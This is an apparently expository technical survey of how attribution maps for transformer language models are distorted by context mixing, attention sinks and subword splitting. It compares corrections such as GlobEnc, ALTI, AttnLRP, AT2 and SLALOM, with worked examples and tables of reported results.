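Attention moves information between positions a little further in each layer. A text of three tokens is enough to show how this context mixing builds up. Suppose each position divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier positions. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this pattern for a network before training, when nothing yet makes one token attend to another in particular. Attention rollout mixes these weights half and half with the identity matrix:

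$$\hat{A} = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix} + \frac12 I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac34 & 0 \\ \tfrac16 & \tfrac16 & \tfrac23 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row gives the scores for a prediction at the third token. Multiplying the matrix by itself adds layers:

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
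|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/6 (17%) | 2/3 (67%) |
| 2 | 23/72 (32%) | 17/72 (24%) | 4/9 (44%) |
| 3 | 45% | 25% | 30% |
| 12 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

After two layers, the first token scores higher than the second, although the third position attends to them equally in both layers. This happens because, after one layer, a quarter of the second position's content comes from the first token. When the third position gives the second position a weight of 1/6, a quarter of that weight, or 1/24, goes to the first token. The first position loses no weight this way because it has no earlier position to attend to.

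If a network only did this averaging, the scores would be correct. The vector at the third position would be 32 percent first token, and an input gradient would give the same proportions. It would be a mistake to assign the second layer's weights alone (1/6, 1/6 and 2/3) to the input tokens, because that would give the third token 67 percent instead of 44.

Unlike interpolation, context mixing is therefore part of the network's computation and changes with the text. Its effect on the map also differs, because interpolation blurs a map, while ignoring context mixing in this example makes the map too concentrated on the latest token.

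The 94 percent in the last row shouldn't be taken as a description of real models. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) derives a similar drift towards early tokens from the causal mask, but finds that position codes favouring nearby tokens partly offset it. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compared rollout with the measured influence of input tokens in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Adapting the identity's share to each layer reduced the average discrepancy by about 85 percent compared with a fixed share. Much of the error in ordinary rollout maps therefore seems to come from using the same share in every layer.

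### How much of its own token a position keeps

The best-known measurement of mixing in a trained model is from BERT, a 12-layer text encoder from 2018 that has no causal mask. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, computed the gradient of each hidden vector with respect to every input token. The length of the gradient, divided by the total over all tokens, is the token's share:

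$$c_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

They did this for 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

By the end, nearly nine tenths of a typical position's measured content came from other tokens. This may overstate the mixing, because lengths can't cancel and so the weak effects of 57 other tokens add up to a large total. An equal share for each of the 58 tokens would be 1.7 percent, and the position's own token still had about six times that.

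To test whether last-layer vectors still identify their input tokens, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from those vectors back to the input embeddings and looked for the nearest token in the same text. This found the right token 93 percent of the time. A position can evidently take most of its content from other positions and still contain a clear record of which token started there.

The fact that a vector reveals its own token is only weak support for assigning the vector's score to that token. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a proof that the vector at the last token almost surely determines a text generator's entire input, and reports that billions of comparisons on six models found no two inputs with the same vector. If one vector is enough to reconstruct the whole text, it will reveal its own token whether or not the model uses it for that token.

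Newer work gives more reason to doubt that hidden vectors keep their token's identity. Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, found that the alignment between a hidden vector and its token's embedding drops substantially by the middle layers, though they give no figures. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) reports that vectors from about the eighth layer on can no longer be interpreted through their embeddings. A standard model supplies a token's identity only once, at the input, and *TIDE* (2026) proposes supplying it again at every layer.

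These results don't contradict the 93 percent figure. When Brunner and colleagues compared hidden vectors with the embeddings directly, without the trained map, their success rate also fell steadily after the fourth layer. The network may still encode the token's identity in a different form, and a direct comparison can't distinguish that from losing it.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also found that attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions. A map that links plausibly related words is therefore poor evidence that the model relates them.

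Even when the hidden vector at a position still encodes its own token, it also encodes other information. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, split the hidden vectors of GPT-2 Small into groups of directions that were as independent as possible. At the word "a" in a text about software licences, one group encoded the current token, another the previous word ("under"), a third the approximate position in the text and a fourth the topic. A single score for that position can't show which of these the model used.

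### Information stored at the ends of words and sentences

Mixing doesn't scatter information at random. Some of it collects at particular tokens, which makes the error in a hidden-position map more systematic.

The clearest evidence comes from words split into more than one token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama 2-7B normally reads as one token and cut them in two. They compared the vector at the second piece, near the end of the network, with the vector for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

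The second piece is the same in both words, so the difference must come from what attention brings over from the first piece. To find where this happens, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one attention layer at "or" from the run on "poor" into the run on "error". Copying the second layer's output closed an average of 53 percent of the remaining distance to "poor" across 6,409 such pairs, more than copying the output of any other single layer.

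The swap had much less effect on ordinary two-word sequences with the same last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat". It closed 6 percent of the gap for these sequences and 51 percent for split words, on a measure that suited both cases. So the transfer is mostly part of assembling words from their pieces, and attention does not do it equally for all neighbouring tokens.

Within a few layers, the position of "or" represents "poor". A score computed there applies to the whole word, but the map would colour only its last two letters. Longer words need more layers, and words cut into six pieces were mostly complete after seven layers. All twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested worked this way. Models with rotary position codes, which let attention use the distance between tokens directly, needed one to five layers, and those with learned codes for absolute positions needed five to ten.

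The experiment covers only words that also exist as a single token, because the single-token version serves as the reference. This excludes rare words and most names, which the tokenizer always splits.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites Geva and colleagues' finding that information about a named person or place collects at the last token of the name. It also cites Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that the vector at a full stop contains a summary of the sentence before it.

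When a hidden-position map peaks at a full stop, the model may therefore be using information stored at that position that came from other words. As with outlier patches in images, two interventions would distinguish this from an effect of the full stop itself. One replaces the full stop with a semicolon, and the other replaces only the full stop's hidden vector with one from a different sentence. If only the second changes the output, the score should be attributed to the words of the sentence.

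### Scores that concentrate on the latest token

Input methods may also spread scores too little. Huang and Hahn used integrated gradients to find which input tokens produced a given activation in GPT-2, and warn that the scores are "usually too concentrated at the most recent token".

This is a remark in an appendix, not a measurement, and it concerns activations inside the network rather than the model's predictions. The appendix also mentions that the scores usually spread so evenly over many tokens that the highlighting becomes invisible. Both remarks can be true of the same map. In a text of 1,000 tokens, for example, the latest token could have 30 percent of the total score while each of the others has about 0.07 percent.

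A strong peak at the latest token is to be expected here. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so a token's own embedding has a direct route to the vectors at its position in all later layers, and Huang and Hahn were explaining activations at that position. In BERT, too, a position's own token was the largest contributor in 70 percent of cases even in the last two layers. Nobody knows what share the latest token should receive, so calling the scores "too concentrated" is a judgement about plausibility.

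Their method also leaves out some tokens by design, because it holds the attention weights fixed. Suppose a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, and the model predicts "B" by looking up what followed the first "A". All three tokens affect the prediction, but with fixed attention only "B" gets credit, since the two "A"s only direct attention to it. DAVE has the same limitation for images. Huang and Hahn nonetheless found the scores more plausible with the weights fixed.

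### Tokens that attract attention without content

Attention weights can also overstate a token's contribution for reasons that have little to do with mixing. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink token as one that receives far more attention than its contribution justifies. In LLaMA and similar models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98 percent of attention heads. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt, almost 80 percent of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the marker that opens every text.

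The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. Putting it on the first token has little effect if that token's value vector, the content that attention copies, is short. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. When the previous token was an apostrophe, the head attended to it sharply, and otherwise it attended to the opening marker. The marker had the shortest value vector in the text and the apostrophe the longest.

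A token can receive most of a head's attention but contribute little to its output. For example, if a head gives 80 percent of its attention to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1 and 20 percent to a word whose value vector has length 2, the sink adds a vector of length 0.08 and the word adds one of length 0.4. Measured by length, the sink's share of the contribution is about 17 percent.

Attention rollout concentrates more of the score on the first token with every layer. If each position gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token, and rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity matrix, then each layer moves 40 percent of the score still on other tokens to the first token. After twelve layers, the first token has 99.8 percent of the total.

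Unlike the high-norm patches in vision transformers, the first token of a text generator can't hold information about the whole input. The causal mask stops it from receiving information from later tokens, so at each layer its vector is the same for every text that starts with it. A high attention weight on it therefore never means that information has moved there from elsewhere in the text.

BERT's sinks are the tokens that separate sentences. Brunner and colleagues offer a way to check whether attention to them matters. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors that a head copies from each token. If some change $\tilde{A}$ to the attention weights satisfies $\tilde{A} T = 0$, then

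$$(A + \tilde{A})\,T = A\,T,$$

and the head's output is the same as before. Such changes always exist when the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions, which is 64 in BERT. Two tokens with identical vectors are the simplest case, because moving attention from one to the other has no effect. Brunner and colleagues removed the part of the weights that can't affect the output. In the middle layers, the peak at the separators disappeared.

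Deleting a sink probably has an effect even though the token has no content, so methods based on removal may not be safe from sinks. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in the input of Gemma 7B (for example, "greatest" to "best") and tracked the effect on the vectors at other positions. Without the opening marker, the change spread much more strongly, and the attention patterns of the heads they examined became much smoother. They conclude that sinks slow down mixing between positions, because attention to the first token copies almost nothing.

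Deleting the sink may therefore disturb the computation at every other position and give the sink a large score. The output may really depend on the marker being there, so that score isn't leakage. But the same marker opens every text, so it can't explain why the model predicts "is" after one text and "are" after another. Removal scores for other tokens are probably less affected as long as the sink stays in place. If a text has no opening marker and its first word acts as the sink, deleting that word both removes its meaning and changes the sink.

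### Words split into several tokens

Token scores have the opposite resolution problem to image maps, because tokenizers often split the words people want to compare into smaller pieces. Comparing those words requires combining the scores of their pieces, and the obvious options are the sum, the mean and the maximum.

The right choice depends on what the scores measure. In each row below, removing the whole two-piece word would lower the output by 4:

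| How the pieces get their scores | Scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the total effect | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Shares with opposite signs | 6, −2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Deletion, if the word needs both pieces | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Deletion, if one piece is enough | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing suits methods whose scores add up to a total, such as integrated gradients and rollout, because it leaves that total unchanged. When the scores come from deleting one piece at a time, summing can count a word twice. In the last row, no pooling rule can recover the word's effect from the piece scores, so it is better to delete the whole word at once.

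Gradient lengths have no meaningful total, so there is no clear way to combine the scores of a word's pieces. Adding them favours words with many pieces, and rare words usually have more pieces than common ones. Taking the maximum also favours these words, though less. If the scores are pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the score of a one-piece word averages 0, while the highest score in a four-piece word averages about 1.03. Taking the mean removes this advantage, but it can hide one important piece among three unimportant ones.

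Der and colleagues faced the same choice when combining the activity of internal features, which are directions in a model's vectors that correspond to a recognisable property of the text, over a whole turn of a conversation. They found by inspection that sums described the turn far more reliably than maxima. The turns contained up to hundreds of tokens, so this result is only a loose guide for words split into two or three tokens.

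They also describe averaging over tokens as a low-pass filter, and their results show how much it removes. A network trained to reproduce averages over a turn had an error of 0.10 on those averages and 1.80 on single tokens, on a scale where predicting all zeros gives an error of 1.

Pooling over a word corrects one kind of displacement. If a hidden-position method puts the score for "poor" on its second piece, "or", summing over both pieces returns the score to the word. Pooling can't correct a score that has moved to the full stop, because that token is outside the word.

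Pooling also relies on the model combining the pieces into one word, which it sometimes fails to do. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2-7B predicted suitable continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the last piece were the start of "draft" or "diet". Separate scores for "advance" and "d" could help a developer find this error, but a single score for "advanced" would hide it.

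## Corrections for token scores and how they fare

Pooling the scores of a word's pieces can't undo the mixing inside the network. Some corrections replace attention weights with a better measure of what each layer moves between positions. Others pass the output score back through the layers to the input, and others remove tokens and record how the output changes.

### Measuring what attention moves

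Attention rollout takes the attention weight as the size of a token's contribution, which sink tokens show to be unreliable. It also assumes that half of every new vector comes from the old vector at the same position. *GlobEnc* and a similar method called ALTI drop both assumptions by looking at the vectors themselves. Let $\alpha^h_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$, and $f^h(x_j)$ the vector that the head copies from that token. The contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ is then

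$$z_{i \leftarrow j} = \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij} \, f^h(x_j) \; + \; \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } j = i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The second term is the residual connection, which adds the position's old vector to the new one. Suppose the old vector has length 8, and attention divides its weight equally between the position and one other token. If the vectors from both have length 2 and point in the same direction as the old one, the position contributes 8 + 1 = 9 to its new vector and the other token contributes 1. The position's share is therefore 90 percent, but rollout would estimate it as 75 percent.

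Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, use the length of $z_{i \leftarrow j}$ as the contribution, include the layer's two normalization steps (which rescale vectors), and multiply the resulting matrices through the layers as rollout does. They leave out the feed-forward part of each layer, because its nonlinearity does not split into a sum over tokens. To test each component, they computed the rank correlation between the token scores of a fine-tuned BERT and the length of gradient times input:

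| What the layer matrices include | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Attention weights, residual fixed at one half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus the first normalization | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

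Most of the gain comes from the vector lengths and the actual residual. Adding only the first normalization removes that gain, so including more of a layer's components doesn't necessarily make the scores more accurate. The test shows only that GlobEnc agrees with another attribution method, which has its own faults.

Length ignores direction. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore propose ALTI, which scores a token by how close its contribution lies to the position's full output vector $y_i$:

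$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\; \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1 \big),$$

where $T_i(x_j)$ is the token's contribution after normalization and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up absolute values. Suppose three tokens contribute (4, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), which add up to (4, 0). By length, their shares are 40, 30 and 30 percent. ALTI gives the first token everything, because the other two cancel. But removing only the second token would change the sum to (4, −3), and its ALTI score of zero hides this.

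Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa by deleting up to half of the tokens in order of score. In a second test, they kept only those tokens. ALTI beat gradients and integrated gradients on all four datasets, by a small margin on short sentences and by a clear one on long reviews.

Mohebbi and colleagues' value zeroing (2023) measures mixing by setting one token's value vector to zero, keeping the attention weights unchanged, and recording how much the vectors at other positions change. In the three-token example, the second token would get a score. Its drawback is that it needs many forward passes, as Huang and Chan (2026) note in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

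### Relevance rules for products and softmax

The proportional rule of layer-wise relevance propagation works for sums, but attention multiplies weights by value vectors, and both depend on the text. The weights also come from a softmax, which turns raw match scores into weights that add up to 1.

The two main variants differ in how they divide relevance between attention weights and value vectors. CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022) holds the attention weights constant and sends all the relevance to the value vectors. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) gives half to each. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 produce an output of 2 with relevance 2, CP-LRP gives 2 to the value, while AttnLRP gives 1 to the value and 1 to the weight.

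AttnLRP then has to pass the weights' relevance back through the softmax. For raw scores $Z_i$ and weights $A_i$, its rule is

$$R_{Z_i} = Z_i \Big( R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_k R_{A_k} \Big),$$

which is gradient times input for this one step. Each raw score is itself a product of a query and a key, so the relevance is halved again between them. AttnLRP can therefore credit a token that only directs attention elsewhere. CP-LRP can't, and neither can DAVE, for the same reason.

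The softmax rule doesn't preserve total relevance. Raw scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the raw scores receive 0.27 and 0, and the other 0.73 is lost. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) compare this loss to the relevance that a bias term absorbs, because a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. They also show that both variants equal ordinary gradient times input if the software treats certain quantities as constants in the backward pass. Their implementation of AttnLRP ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the existing one.

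### Finding the subject of the verb

Arras and colleagues tested these methods on subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb after a phrase such as "the key to the cabinets". They collected about 29,000 examples from real text, used a parser to find each verb's subject, and explained the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. An earlier benchmark of this kind had marked the first subject in the sentence, even when it belonged to another verb. Correcting this raised one method's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81.

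The table shows the percentage of examples in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject, counting only examples where the model chose the right verb form. ALTI-Logit extends ALTI by dividing up the output score itself. It traces attention back to the input tokens but stops at the feed-forward parts.

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
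|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP, constant attention | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Gradient length | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient times input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

No method performs best on every model. AttnLRP leads by a wide margin on the Llama models but comes third on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Gradient length ties for first place on BERT-base but is barely better than random on Llama. On Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit gave high scores to the start-of-text marker, a known sink token.

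GlobEnc's correlations are less impressive given the weak results for gradient times input, the reference they were measured against. However, Modarressi and colleagues pooled the product by taking the vector's length, not by summing its entries.

Even the best methods put most of their positive score outside the subject. On GPT-2 XL, the highest share inside it was 41 percent. Some of the score outside the subject may be correct. In "a dog that chases cats", the word "a" also shows that the subject is singular, and a model could well use it. Like the object outlines in image tests, the subject marks where the evidence is expected to be, but models sometimes use evidence elsewhere.

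### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

Leave-one-out, which deletes one token at a time, needs one forward pass per token, so an approximation that needs less compute would be useful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether relevance propagation provides one and reports two problems.

One problem is that the rule for products, which splits the score equally between two factors, can give different scores for the same function depending on how the network groups the multiplication. Take $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 6 to each of the others. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 in both cases.

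You et al. confirmed this on small image classifiers with linear attention, where the order of the multiplications can change without affecting the output. AttnLRP's scores for two orders had a correlation of only 0.79. An ordinary transformer applies a softmax between the two products, which prevents this reordering, so it's unclear how much error the problem causes there.

The other problem is the softmax rule. The comparison uses a BERT that classifies the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and long film reviews (IMDB). The last two columns show the gap in the model's output between removing the lowest-scoring tokens first and removing the highest-scoring ones first, and a larger gap is better.

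| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On short sentences, skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement with leave-one-out. Most of the improvement came from skipping it in the middle and later layers. On long reviews, skipping the softmax made almost no difference.

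The last column casts doubt on leave-one-out as a reference. On IMDB, both variants of relevance propagation ordered the tokens far better than leave-one-out did, probably because of redundancy in the reviews. If a reviewer calls a film "dull" five times, deleting one "dull" barely changes the prediction, so leave-one-out gives all five a low score, although deleting all five could change it. A method that disagrees with leave-one-out on such a text may be right.

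The variants also rank differently in the two comparisons. On BERT, AttnLRP was better at finding the verb's subject, and CP-LRP was better at predicting the effect of single deletions. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but a developer has to decide what the map will be used for before choosing a variant.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use removal to find out which attention weights are informative. Their method, AT2, scores a source $i$, which can be a token or a sentence, as

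$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_{\ell h}(i),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that the generated text pays to the source in head $h$ of layer $\ell$. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every text. To learn them, AT2 takes 2,000 training examples, hides a random half of the tokens 32 times in each, and fits the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens predict how likely the model is to generate the same text. A head that mostly attends to a sink can end up with a coefficient near zero.

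The main alternative, used by ContextCite, is to fit a separate linear model to each text from its own set of removals. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with this approach on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, using 400 examples from each of several datasets. They measured how much the likelihood of the answer fell after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 performed about as well as separate linear models fitted with many removals each. It also performed well on Phi-3.5-Mini, where the plain average over all heads did badly, and when trained on a generic dataset.

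Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Each explanation then takes less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. Fitting a separate linear model to each text takes at least 32 forward passes, so AT2 uses less total compute after roughly 2,000 explanations, or 250 if each linear model uses 256 passes.

AT2 measures only direct attention from the answer to the source, so a token-level map can still highlight a full stop instead of the words whose content has moved there. Scores for whole sentences avoid this error because the full stop and those words are in the same sentence.

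### Equal amounts of text

Removal tests for text, like those for images, can favour a method for reasons unrelated to the model. A common soft version keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and blanks the embeddings of the others. Huang and Chan noticed that methods with higher average scores therefore keep more words. On IMDB reviews, random scoring kept 80 words on average and value zeroing kept 8. So random scoring got 0.132 in the test of whether the kept words are sufficient, while value zeroing got 0.032.

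They corrected this by raising a method's scores to whatever power makes the expected share of kept words equal a target, then averaging over targets from 5 to 95 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, random scores then fell to last place for sufficiency, with averages of 0.427 and 0.365. The best methods reached 0.505 and 0.467, and value zeroing was close behind at 0.495 and 0.463. But most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept.

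The opposite test removes the high-scoring words. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on this test for both models. On one of the models, its lead depends on a single dataset, BoolQ, where scores can go well above 1 and Grad-ELLM got 2.40. Over the other four datasets, value zeroing had the highest average, 0.57 compared with 0.55 for Grad-ELLM.

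### When the model already knows the answer

A document can support an answer that the model would have given without it. To create this situation, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three language models on cybersecurity texts. They wrote contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each combining three passages from the fine-tuning texts with three that the models had never seen. They ran four removal-based or related methods, including ContextCite, before and after fine-tuning.

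Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale that gives more weight to the top ranks and scores identical rankings as 1. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.31, so some of the methods were close to chance. TracLLM's agreement was only 0.34 to 0.37, even though its top three passages alone recovered 75 to 100 percent of the accuracy gained from the full context.

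Trinh and colleagues conclude that the scores are unfaithful, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score whatever the model has learned. That conclusion depends on what the score is for. If the model no longer needs a passage, removing the passage has no effect, and a low score is correct. But it would mislead someone who wants to know which passage to cite as support. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, which could be measured by running each method twice on the same model.

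They also tried to use the scores to tell whether a passage came from the fine-tuning texts. The best result was 52 percent correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The methods were not designed for this task, but the result shows that a low score doesn't indicate whether a passage is irrelevant or the model has already learned it.

### Why transformers are not additive

Many of these methods give each token one number and implicitly treat the output as a sum:

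$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i).$$

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that a transformer without position codes can't compute such a function, apart from trivial cases. The proof uses a text that repeats one word:

1. Every copy of the word has the same value vector.
2. The attention weights add up to 1, so attention outputs an average of identical vectors, which is that same vector.
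3. The layer's output is therefore the same for one copy, two copies or ten, and so is the next layer's.
4. An additive function with a nonzero weight for the word would have to change with each copy.

The argument is weaker for real transformers, because they have position codes that could reveal the length of the text. An opening marker also weakens it, because the marker's share of the attention falls as the number of copies grows. Leemann and colleagues reply that a network of reasonable size could not undo the averaging for every possible text. Their experiment supports this. They trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, all with position codes, on artificial texts in which ten words had fixed weights that were added together. When they repeated the word "perfect", the transformers' output stayed almost constant, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well.

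The proof implies that no fixed list of one weight per token can exactly predict the output for every text, but such scores may still be useful for a particular text. In Trinh and colleagues' own measurements on three standard datasets, the rank correlation between the effects predicted by ContextCite's linear models and the actual effects of random removals was between 0.77 and 0.97. Rank correlation is a lenient test because it checks only the order of the effects, but values this high are hard to explain if additive scores fail altogether.

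### Two scores per token, or one per phrase

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that imitates the averaging. SLALOM gives each token a value $v$ and an importance $s$, and predicts

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}} .$$

A token's value is the output it would produce alone, and its importance determines its weight relative to other tokens. Suppose "superb" has a value of 4 and three times the weight of "slow", which has a value of −2. Together they give ¾ × 4 − ¼ × 2 = 2.5. Without "slow" the output is 4, and without "superb" it is −2. A leave-one-out score is the full output minus the output without the token, so "slow" scores −1.5 and "superb" scores 4.5. These scores add up to 3 rather than 2.5, so they don't reproduce the output even in this small case.

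In a test that removed up to ten random tokens from reviews, SLALOM predicted the change in the model's output with up to 70 percent less squared error than the next best method, relevance propagation. It was not much better at ranking tokens. In a deletion test averaged over three models, SLALOM and SHAP tied at 0.032 (lower is better), and relevance propagation scored 0.041. SLALOM was also slower, taking 3.8 seconds per text compared with 0.02 for relevance propagation.

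SLALOM ignores word order and scores each token separately, so it can't represent a phrase whose meaning differs from that of its words. Huang and Chan show a negative film review in which the decisive words are "very little positive". The word "positive" alone suggests a favorable review, so one score for the whole phrase would be clearer. Similarly, in the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$, one score of 24 for the group is correct, but any division of it among the three inputs is a convention. You et al. cite a proof that, for polynomial functions with correlated inputs, no method that scores single features can be faithful.

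Scoring longer spans accounts only for interactions within each span. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may have no effect, so both may still get low scores. Someone also has to choose the spans, and a sentence-level score can't show which word in the sentence mattered.

### Models trained with missing words

Blank embeddings and deleted words can cause missingness bias in text, as blanked pixels do in images. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this by changing how they train the model. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that learns to restore text in which a mask token has replaced a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all. Text with masked tokens is therefore an ordinary input for this model.

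BERT was also trained with a mask token, which Ferrando and colleagues used as the baseline for integrated gradients. But only a small share of each text was masked in BERT's training, so a text made up almost entirely of masks was still unlike its training data, whereas Steerling-8B was trained on texts with every degree of masking.

Madsen and colleagues use the mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients too. Only the two ends of the path from mask to token occur in training, although they state that the model was trained on the states in between. Those states are mixtures, such as half a mask and half the word "key", which never occur in training. Replacing whole tokens with masks would avoid the mixtures but would require more forward passes.

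Masking a word also differs from removing it, because the mask still marks a place where a word belongs. In "the [mask] to the cabinets is", the verb suggests that the missing word is singular, and the model may recover much of what the mask took away. The score then measures what the token adds to the rest of the text, so redundant words still get low scores.

Madsen and colleagues require scores to predict the effects of interventions, but a familiar baseline doesn't guarantee that. The four interpretability metrics all concern Steerling-8B's internal concepts, so they don't test its token scores. One could test the scores by masking random sets of tokens and checking how well the summed scores predict the change in output, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did for AT2.
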